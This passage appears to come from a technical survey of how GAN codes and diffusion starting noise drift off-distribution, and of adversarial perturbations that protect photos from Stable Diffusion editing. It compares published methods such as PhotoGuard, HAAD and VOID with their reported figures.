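The squared length $\|v\|^2$ is then the squared Mahalanobis distance of the code from the mean. Formal tests reject an exact Gaussian, but images generated from codes drawn from this approximation had an FID of 3.28, close to the 2.81 for StyleGAN2's own codes. Codes drawn from a Gaussian fitted directly to W gave an FID of 76.63.

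Both papers add the squared distance to the search as a penalty, so that the search minimises

$$L(I, G(w^{+})) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{18} \|v_i\|^2.$$

Zhu and colleagues found that without the penalty, the code's distance from the average kept growing during the search while the copy barely improved. The penalty is strongest along directions in which natural codes hardly vary and weaker along those in which they vary a lot. Shrinking the whole code towards the average would also weaken components that the copy needs.

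Wulff and Torralba measured the effect in W+ on four StyleGAN2 models. Each pair in the table below gives the result without the penalty, then with it. The distances come from generated pictures, whose true codes are known. For the last column, 22 people compared pictures generated halfway between the codes of two real photos.

| Pictures | LPIPS error of the copy, real photos | Distance from the true code | Preferred the halfway picture made with the penalty |
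|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.15 / 0.20 | 228 / 31 | 90% |
| Cars | 0.11 / 0.15 | 316 / 60 | 66% |
| Horses | 0.15 / 0.22 | 493 / 151 | 67% |
| Churches | 0.13 / 0.21 | 415 / 102 | 57% |

The benefit is smaller outside faces, perhaps because those generators are weaker and give unrealistic halfway pictures either way.

Zhu and colleagues compared their penalised search with an unpenalised one on faces. People preferred the penalised version for 80% of age edits, 69% of pose edits and 79% of lighting edits, but for only 39% of unedited copies. They presumably preferred the penalised edits for their realism, because the unpenalised codes also responded to editing. When the editor aimed for an age of 50, a face-analysis service estimated 53 for the unpenalised faces and 50 for the penalised ones.

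The penalty scores each of the 18 vectors separately, so it can miss bad combinations. Zhu and colleagues note that drawing the 18 vectors independently gives poor pictures even though each one is ordinary. They tried penalties that keep the vectors similar but found no consistent improvement.

Some flawed images come from codes that the mapping network itself produced. Wulff and Torralba compared codes that gave artefacts, such as flower-like patches on a head, with codes that gave clean faces. The codes that gave artefacts had much larger values along the main directions of variation, but were still valid samples from the tails of the Gaussian. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, attributes poor images in such regions to sparse training data, which give the generator little to learn from.

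The same paper's remedy, truncation, moves every code towards the average, $w' = \bar w + \psi(w - \bar w)$ with $\psi < 1$. It worked reliably in W, while most BigGAN models failed when Brock and colleagues removed large values from their codes. Truncation also makes faces less varied, with flatter lighting, less facial hair and lighter skin. Wulff and Torralba compress only the values beyond a threshold, which removes most artefacts and changes other faces less than truncation does.

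### The geometry of starting noise

Diffusion models start from noise whose distribution is known exactly. Stable Diffusion 1.5's 64 × 64 latent grid has four channels, so the starting noise has $n = 16{,}384$ components, each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length is a sum of 16,384 squares with mean 1 and variance 2 each. It therefore has mean 16,384 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2 \times 16{,}384} \approx 181$. Taking the square root gives

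$$\|z\| \approx \sqrt{16{,}384} = 128, \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \frac{181}{2 \times 128} \approx 0.7.$$

Nearly all starting noise lies in a thin shell at a distance of about 128 from zero. Multiplying a typical array by 1.1 increases its length to about 140.8, which is about 18 standard deviations above the average. The change would be hard to notice from the individual values, because the share of components beyond ±3 rises only from 0.27% to 0.64%.

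Arrays can also be too short. The all-zero array has the highest probability density, but random sampling practically never comes near it because the region around it has so little volume compared with the shell. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, use it as an example of an input on which the denoiser may make large errors. Averaging two ordinary arrays also gives one that is too short, with a length of about 90, more than 50 standard deviations below the typical length. Moving between them along the shell avoids this, and some methods for steering hidden activations follow curved paths for a similar reason.

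### What happens when noise is optimised

Tang and colleagues adjusted the noise by gradient ascent to raise a score $r$ of the finished picture,

$$\max_z\; r(M_\theta(z)),$$

where $M_\theta$ is the whole generation process. They optimised the starting noise together with the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each of 50 steps, more than 800,000 numbers in all. With the prompt "black duck" and average brightness as the score, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a white duck after 50 gradient steps. The noise had moved into a region that random sampling practically never reaches. The damage was wrong content, not stains or distortion.

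A common safeguard is a penalty on the length of the noise. The length $r$ of an $n$-dimensional Gaussian vector has a density proportional to $r^{n-1}e^{-r^2/2}$, so the penalty can be its negative logarithm,

$$\frac{r^2}{2} - (n-1)\log r,$$

which is lowest at $r = \sqrt{n-1}$, again about 128. This prevents the 1.1-fold scaling above. But length is a single number, and noise can have the right length without being Gaussian. Add 0.05 to all 16,384 components, for example. The length rises by only 0.16, less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The average of the components, however, normally varies by just 1/128 ≈ 0.008, so it is now more than six standard deviations from zero.

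Checks on the average, variance and histogram would still miss some arrays. For example, sorting the components of a genuine noise array from smallest to largest and writing them back into the grid in that order turns the array into a smooth ramp. Its length, average, variance and histogram don't change, because it contains the same values.

The penalty in Tang and colleagues goes further than length. It splits the noise into $m$ short vectors $z_i$ of $k$ components each and computes

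$$M_1 = \Big\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i\Big\|, \qquad M_2 = \Big\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top} - I\Big\|.$$

For Gaussian noise both are close to zero, and known inequalities bound the probability of larger values. The default is $k = 2$ because $k = 1$ would check the average and variance but not whether different components are correlated. In the example with 0.05 added, the bound for $M_1$ is about 0.00007, so the penalty reacts strongly.

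Gaussian noise remains Gaussian when shuffled, so the method averages the penalty over random reorderings. This makes it sensitive to more kinds of deviation, but it still cannot detect the sorted array, because shuffling makes it indistinguishable from the original noise.

The penalty nonetheless worked in the experiments. Over 1,000 random seeds, the team prompted for black animals while optimizing for brightness, and for white animals while optimizing for darkness. With the penalty, the score rose slightly more slowly, but the pictures matched the prompt better throughout. When the score was instead a model of human preference, which conflicts less with the prompt, the noise drifted more slowly and the penalty made less difference.

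Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INITNO*, optimise only the starting noise, and for another purpose. Given the prompt "a cat and a dog", Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws both animals from some random arrays, but from others it omits one or blends the two. The method looks for these failures in the attention weights at the first denoising step. An object whose name receives little attention anywhere will probably be missing, and two objects with overlapping attention regions will probably merge. Gradient steps change the noise to $\mu + \sigma z$ until both problems disappear, under the penalty

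$$\text{KL} = \tfrac12 \sum_i \big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\big),$$

which is zero only when every $\mu_i$ is 0 and every $\sigma_i$ is 1. Without the penalty, the noise left the Gaussian distribution and the pictures became distorted. Guo and colleagues show examples of this but do not count how often it happened. In their study with 12 volunteers, the full method won 63% of the votes and unmodified Stable Diffusion 4%.

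More recent work still treats drift as a problem. Min, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORIGEN*, report that gradient ascent on starting noise tends to get stuck and to produce unrealistic pictures, even with a penalty on length. Their alternative mixes in fresh noise at every step:

$$z_{i+1} = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\; z_i + \gamma\eta\,\nabla R(z_i) + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\epsilon_i.$$

If the gradient of the score $R$ is zero, each component keeps a variance of $(1-\gamma) + \gamma = 1$, so the noise stays exactly Gaussian. The fresh noise also breaks up patterns such as the sorted ramp. When the gradient is nonzero, the process settles into a compromise between a high score and ordinary noise.

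*CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) optimises the starting noise of generators that need only one denoising step. It optimises several random noise arrays, limiting how far any single score can push the noise and adding a penalty to keep it consistent with the Gaussian, then keeps the best picture. For SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, average agreement with the prompt rose from 0.39 to 0.57 without a loss of image quality. Noise can therefore change enough to alter a picture's content and still give a good picture. It is unclear how much the penalty contributed, because choosing the best of several pictures also raises the score.

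### Failures among ordinary noise

Liu and colleagues tested whether bad pictures come only from starting noise that leaves the Gaussian distribution. Their method, SAGE, searches for ordinary noise that also gives bad pictures. For a prompt such as "A photo of a cat", it takes a random array $z_T$ and looks for a change $d_z$, at most 1 per component, that removes the cat from the picture.

The obvious method, PGD through the whole generation process, runs into vanishing gradients. The gradient is a product of one factor per denoising step. If each factor shrank it by 10%, about 0.5% would remain after 50 steps, but 12% after 20. SAGE therefore adds a shortcut. It puts $d_z$ into the starting noise and also mixes a little of it into the latent at a late step,

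$$z_t^{*} = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d_z,$$

with 20 steps left to go. The gradient can then reach $d_z$ through those 20 steps alone. This is only an approximate guide to how the starting noise affects the picture, so the final picture is always generated without the shortcut. The shortcut hardly affects the picture itself: with and without it, a classifier's top label differed in only 0.02% of 256,000 pairs.

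SAGE checks whether the cat is gone by adding up the probabilities from several classifiers and an object detector, because the search could fool a single classifier while the picture still showed a cat. One of the classifiers was trained on pictures reduced to their edges, so it has to rely on shape rather than texture. In a test of 40 searches, people confirmed 77.5% of the failures found with this classifier in the group and 32.5% of those found without it.

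The full experiment covered 20 common objects and repeated each search 512 times. People then checked the pictures, and statistical tests checked the noise:

| Generator | Search | Searches with a failure confirmed by people | Successful noise arrays that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PGD | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd, a pixel-space diffusion model | PGD | 11.3% | 72.4% |
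| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL, a larger StyleGAN | SAGE | 85.0% | 7.4% |

Some of the pictures were distorted beyond recognition. Starting from the noise array that produced one, Liu and colleagues widened the allowed range of every component until the noise failed the tests or the distortion disappeared. Each time, they found a connected region in which every sample they tried gave a similar distorted picture. The distortion persisted when they changed the prompt, so the prompt did not cause it.

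Other arrays gave natural pictures of a plausible background without the requested object. Random noise also did this for the badly handled categories mentioned earlier, though only 2.7% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Among Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and GLIDE, the search found larger failure regions in the models where random noise failed more often, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

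The noise may not have been as ordinary as the tests suggested. They examined only the average, the variance and the shape of the histogram, so the sorted array would have passed. They were also lenient, accepting an average of up to 0.05, which is more than six standard deviations from zero for 16,384 components. Random sampling may almost never reach the distorted regions, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it can do so with meaningful probability, because even a connected region in so many dimensions can be extremely improbable. If a region limited each of the 16,384 components to values it takes 90% of the time, random noise would land in it about once in $10^{750}$ draws.

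The stronger evidence comes from unoptimised noise. Liu and colleagues also obtained distorted pictures from random samples, though they do not say how often. Some of their random pictures had missing objects, and the merged animals in Guo and colleagues also came from random noise.

Leaving the training distribution is better understood as a risk factor for artefacts than as a full explanation of them, at least for a generator's inputs. A face model can draw a car from a code far outside the region that training filled, while random noise from inside that region sometimes produces a bad picture. Small changes are more likely to ruin the picture far from ordinary inputs, because training has seldom corrected the generator there, but training also leaves weak spots in regions that random sampling reaches.

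The claim may still hold for hidden activations, because an ordinary noise array could produce an off-distribution combination of activations inside the denoiser. None of these experiments measured whether this happens. In practice, checking that the noise is Gaussian would catch crude tampering, such as scaling by 1.1, but not every array that leads to a bad picture.

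## Stable Diffusion: attacking the encoder, the denoiser and the decoder

Someone who wants to protect a photo can only change its pixels. In Stable Diffusion, those changes pass through the encoder, the denoiser and the decoder, and researchers have computed perturbations aimed at each. Their results conflict on which part is weakest.

### Attacks on early autoencoders

Attacks on encoders are older than diffusion editors. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (2017), Kos, Fischer and Song attacked autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. In their scenario, a sender compresses a picture with the encoder and transmits only the latent, which the receiver decodes. An attacker with a copy of the autoencoder gives the sender a picture of a kitten, altered so that the receiver sees something else, such as a request for money.

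Their most successful attack takes a target picture $x_t$ and searches for an altered picture $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\, d(x, x^*) + \|\mathcal{E}(x_t) - \mathcal{E}(x^*)\|_2,$$

where $d$ measures how far the altered picture is from the original $x$. There is no fixed perturbation budget, only the weight $\lambda$, and the changes were not always faint. Of the first 12 house numbers that the team altered so that they would decode as zeros, two already looked like zeros before encoding.

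Another version compared the decoded pictures instead of the latents. It took about three times as long because the decoder had to run at every step. On house numbers, only about 5 of 100 decoded pictures were convincing zeros, compared with about 85 after the latent attack. On faces, it did slightly better than the latent attack. The team also trained a classifier on the latents and searched for pictures that it would mislabel. This fooled the classifier almost every time, but often left the decoded digit unchanged or turned it into a digit other than the target. When the target was a 4, none of the decoded pictures counted as a 4.

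Random noise of the same size hardly changed the decoded digits, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. Kos and colleagues also tried an attack without a target, which pushed the latent as far as possible from its original value, but it usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial picture. They blame the objective, which can always improve by increasing the distance. A fixed budget removes that problem, but the objective still doesn't distinguish changes that affect the decoder's output from those that don't.

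### PhotoGuard's two attacks

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method, PhotoGuard, comes in two forms. The encoder attack solves

$$\delta_{\text{encoder}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2,$$

where $z_{\text{targ}}$ is a target latent, for example that of a plain grey image. The search uses 200 PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. If it succeeds, people still see the photo, but the denoiser receives a latent resembling that of a grey image.

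The prompt still works, though. In one example, the photo shows two men watching tennis and the prompt asks for a wedding. After the encoder attack, the edited picture has visible artefacts but still shows two men in wedding suits. The diffusion attack therefore aims at the finished picture:

$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2.$$

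Here $f$ is the whole editor, including the prompt, and $x_{\text{targ}}$ is a target image such as grey or random noise. In the same example, the suits disappear.

This attack takes a lot of time and memory because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. A graphics card with 40 GB of memory was too small, so the team computed the gradient through only a few steps. In *VOID*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the time and memory used by several protections. PhotoGuard still took 14.4 minutes and 33 GB, while Smooth, which attacks the denoiser's noise estimates at individual steps, took 3.5 minutes and 8.6 GB.

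Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of altered photos with edits of the originals:

| Change to the photo | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same intensity | 0.75 | 19.2 | 82.6 |
| Encoder attack | 0.58 | 14.9 | 130.6 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.50 | 13.6 | 167.6 |

Both attacks clearly had more effect than noise, although an FID based on 60 pictures is a rough estimate. For each photo, the team looked for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original and reused it for the altered version. This rules out the seed as the cause of the difference. But someone trying to edit a protected photo would look for a seed that works on that photo.

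According to *MIRAGE* (2026), later work concentrated on the encoder because differentiating through the whole editor is computationally demanding. *DCT-Shield* (2025) sorts the methods into attacks on the latent, attacks on the denoiser's noise estimate, and combinations of the two. EditShield, for example, maximises the distance between the latents of the original and the protected photo. AdvDM instead raises the denoiser's ordinary training error at randomly chosen steps, so each update needs a gradient through only one denoising step rather than a long chain.

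### One module at a time

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, compared the parts of the editor more systematically. For each module $m$, they searched for the altered photo that most changes the module's output:

$$\max_{x^{\text{adv}}} \|f^m(x,p) - f^m(x^{\text{adv}},p)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x^{\text{adv}}\|_\infty < \varepsilon,$$

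where $p$ is the prompt. The budget was 0.1, about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the search took 15 steps of 0.01.

The test set had 100 photos, each with five prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote by varying the photos' captions. The editor encoded a photo, mixed the latent with a lot of noise (a "strength" of 0.7), and denoised it under the prompt. The search ran 15 denoising steps to save time, while the final edits used 100. Attacks on the denoiser targeted the chosen module at all 15 steps together.

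Four of the eight modules belong to the U-Net. Its ResNet blocks are groups of convolutions whose output is added to their input. Self-attention relates positions in the picture to each other, cross-attention relates them to the words of the prompt, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. The other four are the encoder, the decoder, and a small "quantisation" layer next to each of them. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the results were:

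| Module attacked | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet blocks | 0.076 | 11.8 | 29.89 | 206.3 |
| Feed-forward layers | 0.096 | 13.5 | 31.72 | 190.1 |
| Self-attention | 0.108 | 14.9 | 32.37 | 206.2 |
| Layer before the decoder | 0.169 | 13.4 | 33.17 | 202.8 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 0.198 | 15.5 | 34.18 | 179.0 |
| Decoder | 0.223 | 15.1 | 34.14 | 184.0 |
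| Encoder | 0.226 | 15.6 | 33.82 | 172.5 |
| Layer after the encoder | 0.250 | 16.2 | 34.54 | 168.2 |
| Cross-attention | 0.250 | 16.2 | 34.48 | 171.3 |
| Unaltered photo | 1.000 | – | 34.74 | 167.9 |

SSIM and PSNR compare each edit with the edit of the unaltered photo. Attacking the ResNet blocks did the most damage on all four measures, although attacking self-attention did nearly as much on FID. According to the paper's text, every attack lowered the CLIP score below that of random noise, but in its table the attacks on cross-attention and the layer after the encoder did not. Those two attacks did less damage than noise on every measure shown here.

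Random noise alone lowered SSIM from 1 to 0.198. At this strength, the editor rebuilds much of the picture, and a slightly different photo can lead to quite different details, so a low SSIM doesn't mean the edit failed. Edits of the noisy photos still matched the prompt almost as well as before, with a CLIP score only 0.56 lower, whereas the ResNet attack lowered the score by 4.85.

### Why several attacks did no better than noise

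Perturbing the photo gives an attacker little control over the output of cross-attention, because the keys and values come from the prompt and the photo affects only the queries. A perturbation can shift weight from one word to another, but the output is still a weighted average of the same values. If the values for two words were 1 and 3, the output would stay between 1 and 3 for any query. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the prompt dominates this module, and suggest attacking it through the text instead.

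The encoder attack has a different problem. It maximises the change in the latent but does not account for the editor then scaling the latent down and adding noise. Qiu and colleagues report that by step 700 of 1,000, the scaling has reduced the latent perturbation to about a fifth of its original size, which they regard as a basic weakness of such protections. The photo's own latent shrinks by the same factor, but large shapes remain recognisable under heavy noise, while a faint, irregular pattern does not. Unlike the gradient of an encoder attack, the gradient of an attack on the ResNet blocks passes through the noisy steps, so it contains information about which changes will survive.

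If this explanation is right, the encoder attack should work better on editors that receive the photo's latent without added noise. InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion trained to follow editing instructions, receives this noise-free latent at every denoising step. The encoder attack lowered its SSIM to 0.125, compared with 0.153 for the attack on the ResNet blocks and 0.197 for random noise. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which redraws only a masked area, also receives the encoded photo at every step. All eight attacks on it gave a lower SSIM than random noise did. SSIM was 0.255 for the encoder attack, 0.219 for the ResNet attack and 0.316 for noise.

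The lack of a target may also have weakened the encoder attack. PhotoGuard's encoder attack used a grey image as its target and, even with a smaller budget, clearly beat noise. But it also used 200 search steps instead of 15, and different photos and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the target.

The decoder result is harder to explain. The decoder's output is the finished picture, so this attack resembles PhotoGuard's diffusion attack without a target image. Its gradient has to cross 15 denoising steps and may fade, as it did in the searches for bad starting noise. But fading can't fully explain the result, because the attack on the layer just before the decoder has to cross the same steps and still lowered SSIM to 0.169.

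### From one prompt or model to another

Someone who protects a photo doesn't know which prompt another person will use to edit it, but this mattered little for similar prompts. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed a perturbation with one prompt and edited the photo with another from the same set, the ResNet attack gave an SSIM of 0.074, nearly the same as before.

Transfer between models was less reliable. The table gives CLIP scores for the ResNet attack, with lower scores meaning that the edit matched the prompt less well:

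| Perturbation computed on | Edited with SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 34.54 | 34.74 | 32.03 | 34.45 |
| Random noise | 34.05 | 34.18 | 31.77 | 33.98 |
| SD 1.4 | 30.93 | 31.40 | 29.13 | 33.70 |
| SD 1.5 | 29.73 | 29.89 | 28.48 | 33.30 |
| SD 2.1 | 33.85 | 33.94 | 27.98 | 33.90 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 34.08 | 34.02 | 30.52 | 31.65 |

Perturbations from versions 1.4 and 1.5 worked on version 2.1 almost as well as its own did. Perturbations from version 2.1 had hardly more effect on the older versions than noise. The paper concludes that version 2.1 inherited the older versions' faults and added new ones. The results are consistent with this, but Stability AI trained version 2 from scratch, so version 2.1 cannot have inherited faults through the weights. Similar training data or architecture could produce the same pattern.

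The encoder attack's effect barely depended on which version of Stable Diffusion was used to compute it. Edits with version 1.5 had CLIP scores of 33.82, 33.82 and 33.84 for perturbations computed with versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. This would be expected if the versions share an encoder or have nearly identical ones. This consistency also makes the encoder an attractive target for someone who wants to protect an image but doesn't know which version will be used to edit it, although the attack was weak in this test.

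Salman and colleagues did not expect any perturbation to transfer perfectly to future models. They proposed that developers offer a service for protecting photos and train each new model to fail on the perturbations already in use. This would require the developers' cooperation. That cooperation matters even more because most of the powerful editors, as *MIRAGE* points out, are now available only through an interface that hides the model.

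### Features inside the U-Net

Later methods use particular activations in the denoiser to guide the search. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) uses those in the U-Net's middle block, where the grid is smallest. Earlier work had found directions in these activations, called the h-space, that correspond to meaningful changes in the image, such as a different facial expression.

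Their method, HAAD, mainly protects against fine-tuning, in which someone continues training Stable Diffusion on a few photos of a person so that it can generate new ones. HAAD imitates this process. At each step it updates the middle block's weights $W_h$ to lower the ordinary training loss $L$, and changes the photo to raise the same loss:

$$W_h \leftarrow W_h - l\,\nabla_{W_h} L, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\eta,\eta]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big).$$

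Here $l$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes and $\eta$ is the budget. Only the middle block of the model adapts during the search. Despite its name, the attack does not directly maximise the change in the h-space. A lighter variant, HAAD-KV, adapts only the weights that compute keys and values in the middle block's cross-attention, reducing the number of adapted weights from 97 million to 5.2 million.

With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, HAAD lowered the similarity between generated faces and the real person from 0.690 to 0.518 after one common form of fine-tuning, and HAAD-KV to 0.508, while AdvDM raised it to 0.763. A detector still found a face in 90% of the pictures with HAAD-KV. HAAD's perturbations also transferred between Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 with little loss of strength.

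HAAD and HAAD-KV had a small effect on editing in a preliminary test. HAAD lowered the CLIP similarity between edited and reference faces from 79.3 to 76.1, and HAAD-KV lowered it to 75.6, compared with 75.5 for an earlier method, ACE. HAAD did better in the larger comparison by Qiu and colleagues, which used a budget of 8/255 for all methods. Averaged over three editing methods, its FID was 78, compared with 44 for the attack by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 23 for PhotoGuard and 6 for random noise. Only two of the other 23 existing protections in the comparison scored higher than HAAD, so the middle block seems to be a useful guide but not clearly the best one.

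Guo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Inpainting*, instead collected features from every depth of the U-Net. They joined the outputs of all its blocks into one long vector $F$ and maximised

$$\|F(x+\delta) - \bar F(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\bar F(x)$ is the original photo's average feature vector over many random starting noises. During the search, the method skips any starting noise for which the protected photo's features are already far from this average. This concentrates the budget on the cases in which the protection would otherwise fail. It also enlarges and shrinks the mask at random, because the protector can't know which area someone will redraw.

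The team tested the method with a budget of 16/255 on 42 photos, using masks that it had not used to compute the perturbations. It then repeated the test with five starting noises per edit and kept the most successful manipulation. Lower numbers mean stronger protection:

| Protection | SSIM, single attempt | SSIM, best of five | Face similarity, single attempt | Face similarity, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
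| PhotoGuard | 0.600 | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.877 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.477 | 0.625 | 0.571 | 0.778 |
| Anti-Inpainting | 0.414 | 0.618 | 0.491 | 0.805 |

DiffusionGuard, an earlier method, attacks the denoiser and also varies the mask. Anti-Inpainting protected images better than both alternatives when the user made a single editing attempt. With five attempts, it was only slightly better than DiffusionGuard on SSIM and was worse on face similarity. Users can try again with almost no effort, so the single-attempt results overstate the protection.

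When the researchers left out parts of the feature vector, both the shrinking and the enlarging halves of the U-Net proved important. This supports using features from several depths, although the varied masks and the selection of starting noise also affect the comparison with PhotoGuard. Perturbations computed on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter kept most of their effect on the version 2.0 inpainter, which has the same architecture but different training. SSIM on version 2.0 was 0.458, compared with 0.610 for PhotoGuard.

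### How much does the encoder amplify a perturbation?

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, attribute Stable Diffusion's vulnerability to its encoder. They cite earlier measurements in which the change in the latent was up to 10 times the change in the pixels. Qiu and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion about part of the encoder. They report Lipschitz constants, where the constant $K$ is the smallest number for which

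$$\|\mathcal{E}(x) - \mathcal{E}(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. A constant below 1 means that the encoder always shrinks differences.

Stable Diffusion's encoder computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every number in the latent. The latent is then a random draw, $z = \mu + \sigma \odot n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise. Qiu and colleagues report an average constant of 0.78 for the mean output and 6.46 for the variance output across five encoders. For Stable Diffusion 1's encoder, the values are 0.67 and 5.59. They conclude that the mean output weakens protective perturbations.

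If both sources used the same measure, a constant of 0.67 would rule out a tenfold change in the mean. But neither the ratio nor the table of constants comes with a stated norm or pixel scale, and differences in these could alone explain the gap. A 512 × 512 photo has 786,432 pixel values, 48 times as many as the 16,384 numbers in its latent. If the 0.67 compares the total Euclidean lengths of the two changes, the ratio of the average changes per number is $\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$ times larger, or 4.7. If the constant also refers to pixel values from −1 to 1 and the other measurement to values from 0 to 1, the ratio doubles to 9.3, which is close to the tenfold change.

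Even a ratio with clear units would be a poor measure of damage. Stable Diffusion multiplies its latents by 0.18215 so that their standard deviation is close to 1. A pixel change of 8/255, amplified tenfold, shifts a latent value by 0.31. That is about a third of a standard deviation if the latents are measured after this scaling, but only 0.06 of a standard deviation if they are measured before it. Whether such a shift ruins the edit depends on how the denoiser responds to its direction.

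The constants for the mean and the variance are not directly comparable with each other either. Stable Diffusion's encoder outputs the logarithm of the variance, so $\sigma$ grows exponentially with that output. High sensitivity in this output is therefore harmless until the shift is large enough, and then the damage rises quickly. If the output for some latent number is −18, then $\sigma = e^{-9} \approx 0.0001$, and the random draw makes no visible difference. Raising the output by 6.5 gives $\sigma \approx 0.003$, which is still negligible. Raising it by 22 gives $\sigma \approx 7$, which is more than the normal spread of the unscaled latents, and the noise overwhelms the photo.

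VOID, the protection that Qiu and colleagues built on this finding, searches for the perturbation that maximises the sum of all $\sigma_i$. A second term weakens the prompt's influence by making the denoiser's noise estimates with and without the prompt more alike. VOID also restricts the perturbation to the half of the photo where people are least likely to notice it. Most of the protection comes from the variance term, which alone gave an average FID of 366. The complete method, which protects less strongly to keep the photo looking clean, gave 344 in the same test.

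Against three editing methods, VOID reached an average FID of 326, compared with 161 for the strongest of 24 earlier protections, and the edited pictures turned into noise. Latents of photos protected by the earlier methods still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.65 to the originals, while for VOID the similarity was close to zero. Adding more noise during editing did not overcome VOID's protection. When the editor started from step 900, where hardly anything of the photo remains, the FID for Smooth fell to 7, but for VOID it stayed at 306. The most likely reason is that $\sigma$ had become so large that the encoder's random draw still dominated after the editor had scaled the latent down.

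This mechanism does not operate in an editor that skips the random draw and uses only the mean, as Kos and colleagues did in their main experiments. VOID is also weaker against the diffusion transformer FLUX.1 Kontext. Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave an FID of 105 on that model, and the edited images had false colours and distorted content instead of pure noise. That FID is still much higher than the 28 for Smooth.

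Zhang, Xu and colleagues call the ResNet blocks the most vulnerable component, whereas Xue and Chen emphasize the encoder. These claims do not necessarily conflict, because the module experiment compares objectives for finding perturbations. Every perturbation in it enters through the encoder, including those that target the denoiser. The ResNet blocks' activations are a good guide to which pixel changes ruin an edit, but the same blocks might be far less fragile if they received the pixels directly. Xue and Chen's attacks hardly affected edits by models that work without an encoder.

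## Pixel-space diffusion models: does the denoiser resist by itself?

Pixel-space diffusion models have no encoder, so attacks on them can show how fragile the denoiser is on its own. If the denoiser is a weak part, these attacks should succeed.

### The same attack with and without an encoder

Xue and Chen ran the same attack on three latent and three pixel-space models in 2024. They used a common attack objective, which raises the denoiser's error in estimating the noise:

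$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|_2^2, \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

For a latent model, $\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)$ replaces $x+\delta$. They then edited the altered photos with SDEdit, a method that adds noise to a photo and lets the model denoise it again. The table gives the FID of the edits for three perturbation budgets:

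| Model | Works on | Unaltered photos | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | latents | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

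At 8/255, the FID rose by 55 to 134 points for the latent models and by at most 2 for the pixel-space models. The high starting FIDs of some pixel-space models don't explain the difference, because DiT also started high and still got much worse.

The type of denoiser doesn't explain the difference either, since DiT uses a transformer and Stable Diffusion a U-Net, and both failed. DiT and Guided Diffusion are the closest match because both were trained on ImageNet and work at 256 × 256 pixels. At 8/255, FID rose by 55 for DiT and by 1 for Guided Diffusion.

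Other scores changed a little more. At 16/255, the SSIM between the edit and the original photo fell from 0.66 to 0.57 for Guided Diffusion, from 0.84 to 0.76 for the second stage of DeepFloyd IF, and from 0.68 to 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Traces of the perturbation left in an otherwise successful edit would also lower this score, so the small drops need not mean that the edits failed.

Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and an attack that pushes the noise estimate towards a target image. Neither worked on the pixel-space models, although the evidence for this is example pictures rather than scores. All these attacks came from work on latent models. Their failure suggests that the denoiser is robust but doesn't prove that no damaging perturbation exists.

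### What training on noise can explain

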